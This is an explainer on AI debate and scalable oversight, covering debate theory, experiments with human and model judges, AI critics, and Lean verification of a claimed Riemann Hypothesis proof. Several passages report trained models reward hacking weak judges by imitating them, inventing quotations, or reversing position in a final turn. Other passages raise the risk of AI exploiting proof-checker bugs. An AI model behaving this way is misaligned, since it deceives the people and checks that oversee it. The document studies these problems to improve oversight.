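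The number of raters doesn't grow with the length of the work, but the formula in the published procedure still gives about 20 million ratings for the challenged step. It gives that many even when a shift in the raters' opinions changes the probability of the final conclusion by no more than the size of the shift. The formula served to prove a theorem, and a practical version would presumably need far fewer ratings.

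The larger drawback is that Alice has to write out the whole argument in steps a person could check. For a large program, this would mean explaining how and why every part works. The method doesn't help when no such explanation exists or when it would be too long to write.

### Errors that nobody can find

Debaters could again split a claim and examine one part, as Alice and Bob did with the primes, instead of writing everything out. But in 2020 Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater could still avoid being caught, a difficulty researchers call the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a number that is the product of two very large primes.

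A quick test can show that such a number isn't prime without finding its factors. Alice claims it is prime anyway. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob has run the test, so he knows that at least one of these claims is false. He can't tell which one without factoring the number, and no known method is fast enough. Alice can't locate the error either, but she doesn't need to. Bob picks a range, Alice divides it again, and they repeat this until they reach a single number, which almost certainly isn't a factor. The judge confirms that it isn't, and Alice wins.

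Bob can do no better than guess which subclaim to question. If Alice makes ten subclaims in each of five rounds and the only error is in the last round, guessing will lead Bob to it once in 100,000 debates on average.

In this case Bob could show the judge the quick test. But in a dispute about a business plan or a scientific theory, he might have good reason to think that an argument fails and no short way to prove it. The judge can't accept his word that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the problem also arose unplanned in earlier debate experiments.

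### Putting odds on each step

In *prover-estimator debate*, Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this process on that subclaim until they reach a question a person can answer. If Alice is right about the direction of Bob's error, she earns a reward proportional to the error's size, and Bob loses the same amount.

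Suppose that one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice has to choose one, and she will probably choose a true one, so Bob's estimate is wrong by only ten percentage points. If she makes the same kind of argument in the next round, his error falls to one point at most. She can therefore earn very little from an argument whose flaw she can't find.

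The same rule can hurt an honest Alice. If a correct proof has 100 necessary steps, Bob can give each step a 99% chance of being right and claim that the possible errors never occur together. The hundred 1% chances then add up to certainty that the proof contains an error. Bob is completely wrong about the proof but only one percentage point off on each step, so Alice can show only a tiny error in any one of his estimates.

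To exclude such cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to be *stable*. If the chance of error in each subclaim is at most ε, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number. For the proof with 100 steps, ρ is 100. Now suppose that two thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, and the claim is that most did. Here ρ is only 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority.

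If an argument is stable and Alice can answer every subclaim correctly, she can win by being honest. If the argument isn't stable, an honest Bob can still defeat a false claim, but Alice may lose even when her claim is true. The procedure gives up completeness rather than soundness, which is safer if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. Bob's strategy also has to be adapted to Alice's, and the computing it needs grows very quickly with the number of subclaims in a round. The bound contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion for ten. The first preprint also defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong. Three researchers who had not written that version found and fixed the mistake, and became co-authors on the July 2026 version.

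Mathematical proofs are the clearest example of arguments that depend on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might have to prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use debate for the less exact ones.

### How many questions must a person answer?

Two results from 2026 give very different numbers because they rest on different assumptions about Bob. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits (zeros and ones) a judge must read to decide a debate. Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob gives the position of one that is wrong. For a computation with a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to get the position and three more to compare that step's result with its two inputs.

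They conclude that a judge needs to read only around 20 bits for a question a million bits long, however complex the problem. That is close to the minimum for any question whose answer depends on every bit. The upper limit depends on the size of the computation that checks the debate, and would be about 43 bits for a trillion steps. Most of the 20 bits only tell the judge where to look, so they aren't 20 separate human judgements. The result also assumes that Bob has unlimited computing power and can always find the mistake.

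Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, dropped the assumption that Bob knows which subclaims are false. In their procedure, he either shows that Alice's argument depends too much on single subclaims, in which case she loses at once, or picks a subclaim at random and continues with it.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support a claim, and that a majority would be enough. If there is no majority, at most 49 papers support the claim, so she must be lying about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random would expose a lie at least a quarter of the time. If she instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single lie could be enough to create the majority. Bob's chance of picking that paper is only 1 in 50, so he can object that the argument is too sensitive.

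When Alice has to defend each subclaim with a similar argument, the chances of catching her in each round multiply. If that chance is one in four in each of five rounds, she is caught on average in at least one of every 4⁵ = 1,024 debates. About 4,700 debates, each ending in one human judgement, would catch her with 99% probability. Reading everything would take 99⁵ judgements, or about 9.5 billion.

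Li and colleagues improve on prover-estimator debate in two ways. Their guarantee applies to each question separately, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. They also prove that no procedure can do much better on arguments of this kind if it can only ask for human judgements and can't see how people reach them. Any such procedure needs at least a fixed fraction of ρᵈ answers from the judge, where d is the number of rounds. A better debate format therefore won't let the judge check a delicate argument with few answers. That would require a sturdier argument or more knowledge of how the judge decides.

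A second AI system may be unnecessary when a conclusion would stay the same even if a small share of the human answers were wrong. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally capable systems, one of which has an incentive to tell the truth. They designed procedures with a single prover for these conclusions. If a false conclusion requires more than 1% of the answers to be wrong, a random sample of 500 will miss all the wrong ones less than 1% of the time. The prover must also show that it asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly, and most of the paper's mathematics deals with this. They cite a proof that no such procedure can work for every computation that uses a black box. The counterexample is again a conclusion that depends on every answer.

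### Judges with mistaken beliefs

All these results for human judges define the right answer as whatever the judge would conclude after checking everything. Debate is a way to reach that conclusion with less work, but it doesn't correct the conclusion if it is wrong.

In the dispute about primes, Alice could have chosen 51 instead of 49 as her false prime. Many people think 51 is prime, although it equals 3 × 17. A judge who made this mistake would rule for Alice, and would also have counted 19 primes without any debate. Bob would lose despite being right about the mathematics, because in this theory an honest debater has to predict what the judge will say.

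Random mistakes are easier to deal with than mistakes people share. Chen and colleagues suggest asking the same question in different words, or asking several people and taking the majority answer. If each of five people is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. But if all five were wrongly taught that 51 is prime, asking more people who were taught the same thing doesn't help. Picking subclaims at random gives only partial protection, since Alice still chooses how to split her claim and can build her argument from statements that people tend to misjudge.

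In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras left open whether debate can work when the judge is wrong about some set of questions. The paper on prover-estimator debate still lists systematic human error as a problem for future work.

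## Do debate and AI-written critiques make weaker judges more accurate?

The guarantees for debate assume that the debaters are skilled and that the judge's considered opinion is the right answer, so researchers have also tested debate with fallible judges. Debate raised accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in some experiments, made no difference in others and lowered it in a few. Much of this variation arises because the judge in some experiments couldn't see a text that the debaters had read, while in others it saw everything but wasn't good enough at the task.

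### When the judge can't see the text

Most of the early experiments used QuALITY's questions about long stories. Julian Michael, who led one of them, describes the design in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Two debaters read a story and argue for opposing answers to a question about it. The judge never sees the story, but the debaters can include certified quotations from it in their arguments.

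Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Consultancy stands in for RLHF, where people judge an answer without hearing from an opponent. A judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time in either procedure.

In early experiments from 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people write debates of one or two turns, but these did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023 Michael and colleagues used longer debates between people. Human judges were right 84% of the time after these debates, compared with 74% after consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. Debates between copies of GPT-4 had no such advantage over consultancy.

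Akbir Khan and colleagues had more success with AI debaters in 2024. Without reading the story, weaker AI judges answered 48% of the questions correctly and people answered 60%. Debate raised these figures to 76% and 88%. Selecting more persuasive debaters also made the judges more accurate.

In these experiments, a debater can often win by finding the right sentence. If the question is why a character left home, and one debater quotes the letter in which she explains it, the judge needs little skill to decide. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, so some of the gain came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. Retrieval still helps someone with no time to read a long document, but it doesn't help a person who has read a proof and can't tell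 whether it works.

In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two situations, using weaker AI models as judges. They added maths, programming, logic and image tasks in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate still did better than consultancy, but on these tasks it was not consistently better than having the judge answer alone.

A judge working alone is a stricter baseline than consultancy, because a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time can make the judge less accurate than it would be without advice. A procedure can therefore beat consultancy without helping the judge.

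### When the judge sees everything

Elasky and colleagues studied judges that could see the whole problem. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, then decided whether it agreed with the solution and gave its reasons. After two more rounds of argument, a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In their version of consultancy, the proposer defended its own solution with no critic to reply, so no model had to argue against its own judgment.

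The first experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added competition maths and scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, like the averaged score in the tests of proof checkers. A judge that approves everything scores only 37.8 out of 100 when 60.8% of the solutions are right.

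| Task | Debater / judge | Solution alone | With its author's defence | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
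| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Debate did significantly better than consultancy on five of the eight pairings: both logic pairings, the larger Qwen pairing on code and maths, and gpt-oss on maths. These gains ranged from 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points in ordinary accuracy.

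The maths results are less impressive when compared with the scores for judging the solution alone. Hearing the author defend its solution lowered the scores of all three maths judges by between 7 and 11 points. For gpt-oss, debate only brought the score back to its level with no arguments. But on logic, and for the larger Qwen pairing on code, debate beat judging the solution alone by at least 15 points.

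Gemini 3 Flash is the clearest case of a weak solver becoming a good checker. It solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%. A critic can point to an example grid that the proposed rule gets wrong, and the judge can check that grid and confirm the rule is wrong without knowing the right one. In the code and logic pairings where debate helped, it did so mostly by reducing the share of wrong solutions that judges approved, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

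Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. It isn't enough for the critic to be better at checking than at solving, because that was true of every pairing in the code and logic experiments, including those where debate had no effect.

The gpt-oss judge failed on code in both respects. Its critic was no better than the judge at classifying programs. Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of the judge's correct verdicts and found that it had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of them without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. With a critic, it mostly summarised the two sides' arguments. Because there were only a few pairings, other differences between the models could also explain where debate helped.

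The successful judges may have relied on the critic too. Their final scores on code and logic were within three points of the critic's own. The larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of relevant cases it identified, was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when it was wrong. The critic probably made its mistakes on harder problems, which would account for some of this drop. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was largely "rubber stamping" the critic's verdict, although they had told it to verify the solution for itself.

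A judge that copies the critic does well when the critic is more capable and has no reason to mislead, but it would do just as badly with a dishonest critic. In a comment on the post, another researcher objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't taking part in adversarial debate, and Elasky and colleagues accepted this description. Their experiments are therefore good evidence that a weak judge can benefit from a stronger assistant, but little evidence of how well it could resist a stronger opponent.

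### People judging unfamiliar claims

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people and AI models on the same claims. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. In one pair, the statements were that a European fusion experiment sustained a record 59 megajoules of fusion energy and that it never produced any plasma. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Most of the judges knew little about the subject, though no text was hidden from them.

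People chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. In the main group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. These percentages imply a group of 92 people, with 38 right before the debate and 53 after. In the consultancy group, people could question a single adviser, and accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debate group started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. If the debate had only made people doubt their answers and guess again, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. The final score of 53 out of 92 is also weak evidence on its own, because guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

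In two other groups, people read debates and gave their own verdicts before discussing them with others. Their accuracy also rose, from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, which makes the result more convincing. Across all three groups, about 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, and that final score is very unlikely to be luck. A gain of about ten points is therefore a better estimate than the sixteen points in the main group.

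It is less certain that debate beats consultancy for human judges. The consultancy group had only about 80 people, so the ten-point difference in final accuracy has a margin of error of about 12 points. Another group read a debate about one claim and then judged a different claim on the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4%, which could easily be due to chance.

After a debate, judges' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. Those who reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the sample. Carro and colleagues also combined individual answers into group votes. When they gave more weight to confident voters, the group's accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Live discussion takes more effort to organise than a vote, and it barely changed people's accuracy.

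Debate therefore helped people somewhat, but someone who has to accept or reject a single important claim would still be wrong about two times in five. The statements were also simple factual claims, which Carro and colleagues wrote from sources such as NASA's website, and no subject expert verified them.

### Can weak models stand in for people?

Experiments with human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers often use weaker AI models instead. Carro and colleagues could compare the two directly.

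| Judge | Right before debate (%) | Right after debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People, main group | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

The claim in the paper's title that weaker models don't correct their judgements is too broad. GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and its error rate fell by more than a third. Gemma's was the only statistically significant decline.

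Most of these models were also poor substitutes for people because they could already answer most of the questions correctly. A debate can teach the decisive fact to a person who has never read about fusion experiments, but a model that starts at 92% accuracy has little room to improve and can still switch from a right answer to a wrong one. Gemma started with lower accuracy than the other models in the table, but it ended up close to chance, whereas people who had started close to chance improved.

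Carro and colleagues also tried to give the models false beliefs. For example, they instructed a model to believe that nobody had ever built a working supersonic aircraft, and then showed it a debate about American aviation policy. Under this kind of instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debates and 8.1% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

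These changes are hard to interpret because the instructions asked the model to answer from an assigned point of view but also to abandon it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that keeps giving the false answer may be following the first instruction, unlike a person who actually believes that answer.

A weak model's response to debate is therefore poor evidence of how people would respond. It could understate how much debate helps people if the model already knows the answers or is easily swayed, and overstate it if the model checks technical steps that most people would skip. A better substitute would at least need to roughly match people's accuracy on the same questions before seeing the debate. Even then, researchers would have to test some people to find out whether they make the same mistakes as the model.

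Using several copies of a model as judges doesn't make it more like a group of people. Carro and colleagues tested panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, giving some judges a true belief and others a false one. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, because judges in the minority often gave in whether or not they were right. Panels of seven judges from different models improved their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when they discussed the debate. But these judges also had different personas, so the improvement may not come from using different models.

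Sometimes, however, the judge used in practice is a weak model, not a person. Training can require far more verdicts than people could give, and a developer may use an existing model to judge its successor. In these cases, experiments with model judges are direct evidence about the procedure, even if people would judge differently.

### Training debaters to win

Debate was originally a proposal for training AI systems, but most of these experiments used models that had not been trained to debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the first success in making judges more accurate by training the debaters. It used two-option questions from QuALITY and assigned each debater an answer to defend.

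In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model, the solver, on maths problems about as hard as those in a difficult American school competition. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The solver started slightly below that level but soon overtook it. Neither model had access to the answers. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share in its favour.

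In the comparison condition, only the solver addressed the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its solutions became less accurate. It learned to write comments that imitated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's own responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In the debate condition, the same model also learned to act as a critic, whose reward was the share of verdicts the solver lost. The solver no longer imitated the judge, and the judge's verdicts remained a good guide to correctness for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training without a critic and training with the answer key.

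The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked or know when to stop training. But Kenton and colleagues also slowed debate training by cutting the learning rate to a quarter and using only half of each batch to train the solver's first answer. After the same number of steps, the solver had therefore had less opportunity to learn to fool the judge. This may explain part of the stability, although the solver's behaviour suggests that the critic helped too.

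In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favored longer ones. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which also stopped the critic from explaining subtle mistakes. They think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions didn't help, because it got more reward for attacking them.

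They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic now invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted its claims. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the level the normal judge reached without a reply.

Elasky and colleagues found that replies did not help judges, but their critics were not trained with rewards for deception, and replies matter more when the critic is being deceptive. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the solver's replies became aggressive, with capital letters and accusations, so a calmer debate does not explain the better verdicts.

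In a 2026 experiment, Wells and colleagues used debate to train a model on maths problems, and its solutions became more accurate. But the critic also learned to attack correct solutions in harsh, emotive language, and the weaker judge rejected more and more of them. In one version, the critic began by agreeing with the solution and called it incorrect only in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

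The solver's accuracy can improve even while the judge gets worse, because training depends on which answers get more reward than others. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of right solutions and 1% of wrong ones. A right solution then gets ten times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training would still improve the solver. But anyone who relied on the judge's verdicts would be badly misled, because the judge rejects 90% of right solutions.

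Kenton and colleagues suggest that the results differed partly because Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems, which left it less to learn about maths. The judges, models and rules also differed, so nobody knows which difference mattered most. Both experiments used problems with definite answers, so a judge could check a critic's attack on a correct equation. An unfair attack on a research plan may be impossible to refute in 150 words.

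### Critiques without an opponent

A person may need only a list of possible mistakes, since a single critique worked as well as a full debate in Elasky and colleagues' tests. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries, and people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own summaries were also harder to criticise, so critics have to improve to keep up with the work they are checking.

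In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI similarly used a model called CriticGPT to critique computer code. It caught more bugs than people paid to review code. For bugs that occurred naturally in a model's code, reviewers preferred the AI-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in training examples that people had rated as flawless.

But the critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. A person working with the critic found about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, so the person helped mainly by rejecting false alarms.

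A critic's false alarms can outnumber the real bugs it finds, even when it is fairly accurate. Suppose that 10 of 100 programs have a bug, and the critic finds 8 of these but also objects to 9 of the 90 good programs. More than half of its 17 warnings are false. False warnings do little harm if each warning comes with evidence the reviewer can check, such as an input that is supposed to make the program fail. If the critic warns only that the design looks fragile, a reviewer who doesn't understand the design has to trust the warning or ignore it.

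### Asking questions before the work begins

All these procedures judge work after it is finished. A non-expert who asks for a website may do better to settle the details earlier, since a large program is hard to inspect and change. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) built a system that divides such a request into a tree of small decisions. For each decision, the user can choose between options, rank them, or answer "don't care" or "don't know". The system uses the answers to revise later questions and then writes a detailed specification.

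Zhou and colleagues measured success by generating 37 target specifications from real websites and counting how many of each target's requirements appeared in the finished document.

| Model writing the specification | Its coding tool, no questions | Ordinary conversation | Tree of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

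The paper's headline 54% improvement is the relative gain over ordinary conversation for Gemini. For Claude, the tree of decisions was only about two points better than its coding tool with no questions. The GPT-5 result also needs checking. Its reported overall gain over conversation was 16.7 points, but the gain was at most 12.8 points in any of the specification's five parts, and an average over the same requirements can't rise by more than the largest gain in any part.

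The users in the main experiment were also simulated. An AI model played a non-expert but could see the target specification, so it always had a definite preference to consult, which real customers often lack. Zhou and colleagues hired one human non-expert, who worked through ten cases with GPT-5. The specifications matched the targets better as the person answered more questions, but one person is too few to show how well the method works for others.

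They also built websites from some of the specifications. An AI judge found that websites built with the tree of decisions met 65.6% of the requirements, compared with 33.8% for those built without questions. This is better evidence that early questions save trouble later, though it again depends on a model's judgment.

The method mainly helps users say what they want. Someone who has never built a website can decide whether customers should be able to pay without creating an account, and that decision will improve the specification. But they still can't tell whether the finished program stores card numbers safely.

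## Can a machine checker replace a human reader?

People and AI models can miss mistakes when they judge an argument, and a solver can learn to exploit their habits. A *proof assistant* is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof against fixed logical rules, so confident writing doesn't affect the result. In November 2026, several proof assistants accepted a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, although nobody could explain the whole proof.

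### How a proof assistant works

The best-known proof assistant is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura created in 2013. A user gives it a statement and a proof, both written as code. Suppose the statement is that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean it would amount to this:

For all whole numbers a and b, if a = 2k for some k and b = 2m for some m, then a + b = 2n for some n.

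The proof has to supply an n and show that it works. It can supply n = k + m and cite the rule that 2k + 2m = 2(k + m), which is in Lean's library. If it supplied n = k × m instead, the two sides wouldn't match and Lean would reject the proof.

Lean checks a proof in the same way that many programming languages check kinds of data. These languages reject a program that is declared to return a number but returns text. Lean treats each statement as a kind of data and each proof of that statement as an item of that kind, so it checks a proof by confirming that the code produces an item of the declared kind.

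Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* describes two parts of Lean. The *elaborator* is a large program that translates the user's code, including its shorthand and automatic searches, into elementary steps. The *kernel* is a small program that checks those steps one at a time. If the elaborator makes a mistake in the proof, the kernel should catch it. But the elaborator also translates the theorem's statement, and a mistake there could leave the kernel checking a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

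A proof starts from assumptions called *axioms*. Lean has three standard ones, which match ordinary mathematical practice. One lets a proof treat two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another lets it pick an item from any nonempty collection. The third lets it group items, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4, and treat each group as a single object. Users can add their own axioms, including false ones, or write "sorry" to skip a step. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and a skipped step shows up in that list.

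A complete formal proof is a certificate, like the factors 83 and 97 for 8,051. In *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe Lean's design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel's result depends only on the code, so the author could be a professor or an AI system that tried a million variations. If the kernel is correct, the check is sound even when the author is dishonest. The check is not complete for proofs as mathematicians usually write them, because Lean rejects a correct argument that omits a step any expert could fill in.

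### Twelve referees and a pile of oranges

According to the Kepler conjecture, no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that relied on a long written argument and large computer calculations. Xataka reports that twelve referees for the journal *Annals of Mathematics* spent four years on it and then said they were "99%" sure it was correct.

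The referees had found no fatal error and had almost accepted the result, but they could not check all the calculations. Hales decided that only a machine could finish the check. In January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to write the whole proof in a form that proof assistants could check. He and his collaborators finished in August 2014, using proof assistants older than Lean, and confirmed the result.

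Formalisation on this scale took people more than eleven years, so few theorems seemed worth the trouble. AI systems have made it much faster. De Moura said in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a five-year project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and that AI did the work in 11 days. But an AI system can now produce the code without anyone learning the proof in detail, as people usually do when they spend years writing out every step.

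### The Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines

Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when s is a number above 1. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where i² = −1 and a is the "real part". The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis says that every other number where it is zero has a real part of 1/2. If this is true, the number of primes up to any given size stays very close to a known estimate. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution.

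On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), Alpöge released a four-page note and an archive of Lean code, but no paper. The code contains 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 20 months.

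Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He also mentioned a machine-written prose version and joked that it ran to more than 250,000 pages. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later apologised for the figure.

A day after the announcement, the communities that develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, said they had "full confidence" in the proof. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reprints their statement, in which they apply four tests that Buzzard had published nine days earlier. The theorem stated in the code has to be the right one, the code has to compile (build without errors), it has to prove exactly that theorem, and the proof has to be valid rather than exploit a flaw in Lean. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, documented many of the checks on a public page.

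| Check | Result | Error it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Experts read the formal statement | It is Mathlib's existing version of the hypothesis | A different claim under a famous name |
| Compile all the files | No errors, and dozens of people got the same exported proof | Missing files, or code that works only on the author's computer |
| Compare the Mathlib files with the official ones | Identical, byte for byte | Secret changes to the library's definitions |
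| List the axioms | Only the three standard ones | Skipped steps and extra assumptions, such as the hypothesis itself |
| Compare the proved theorem with a separate copy of the statement | Two tools found an exact match | Altered notation that makes another theorem look like the right one |
| Run other kernels | Four accepted the proof | A bug in Lean's own kernel |
| Rebuild the code in isolation from the network and the rest of the computer | The same exported proof | Outside interference with the build |

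### Reading one line instead of 17 million

The first check in the table required human readers. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can define a complicated statement and call it "TheRiemannHypothesis". In *MENTA v6*, González (2025) announced a formalisation related to the hypothesis and said it contained no "sorry". Within five minutes, another user pointed to a line where a placeholder stood in for the zeta function.

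In Mathlib, the hypothesis is a one-line statement that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one and the line has to exclude that point. The line was in Mathlib before Alpöge released his proof, and specialists had examined it. They only had to understand that line and the definitions behind it, not the 17 million lines of proof.

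Another result provides a way to test those definitions. Maier reports that the proof, combined with an existing formalisation, also yields Robin's inequality. Under this inequality, the divisors of every whole number n above 5,040 add up to less than about 1.781 × n × ln(ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. For n = 10,080, for example, the divisors add up to 39,312, just below the limit of about 39,878. Mathematicians already knew that the inequality holds for all these numbers exactly when the Riemann Hypothesis is true. But the inequality does not involve the zeta function, so a reader can judge whether it is stated correctly in Lean without trusting Mathlib's definition of that function.

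### Checking the checkers

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* says that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. It offers this in response to the concern that having one program check another's work is circular. Lean's kernel has had bugs, but nobody has found a sign that this proof exploits one.

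Independent kernels are especially useful when an AI system writes the proof. A system that keeps changing its code until Lean accepts it could find a bug by chance, just as picking the answer a weak judge rates highest out of thousands can select one the judge got wrong. Rute (2025) warned on a Lean forum that AI could exploit Lean's quirks to make a proof look believable, though this had been rare until then. Some of Alpöge's code skips Lean's usual preliminary checks and relies on the kernel alone. A false theorem could pass all the kernels only if the code exploited a flaw in each of them.

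Even programs developed independently are known to fail in related ways, as *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) notes. Two of the kernels, con-leche and con-ron, therefore come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. That guarantee depends on set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, but it addresses the worry that Lean's rules might contain a contradiction. These additional checks can also be quick, taking about 3 minutes with con-leche and 28 minutes with nanoda, a kernel written in the programming language Rust (HeadTopics, *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*).

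A dishonest author could also attack the computer that runs the check. Lean is a general-purpose programming language, so compiling someone's proof means running their code. *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warns that malicious code could compromise the verification or destroy files. The people checking Alpöge's proof therefore exported its elementary steps as plain data, which a kernel can read without running the original code.

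By the morning of 22 November, Lean's own kernel had accepted every file but had not finished checking the complete export. Comparator, the official tool that compares theorems with their intended statements, had not finished its final stage, and Buzzard had said he was waiting for it. These unfinished runs left little room for doubt, because other kernels had already accepted the full export and two tools had matched the statements. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

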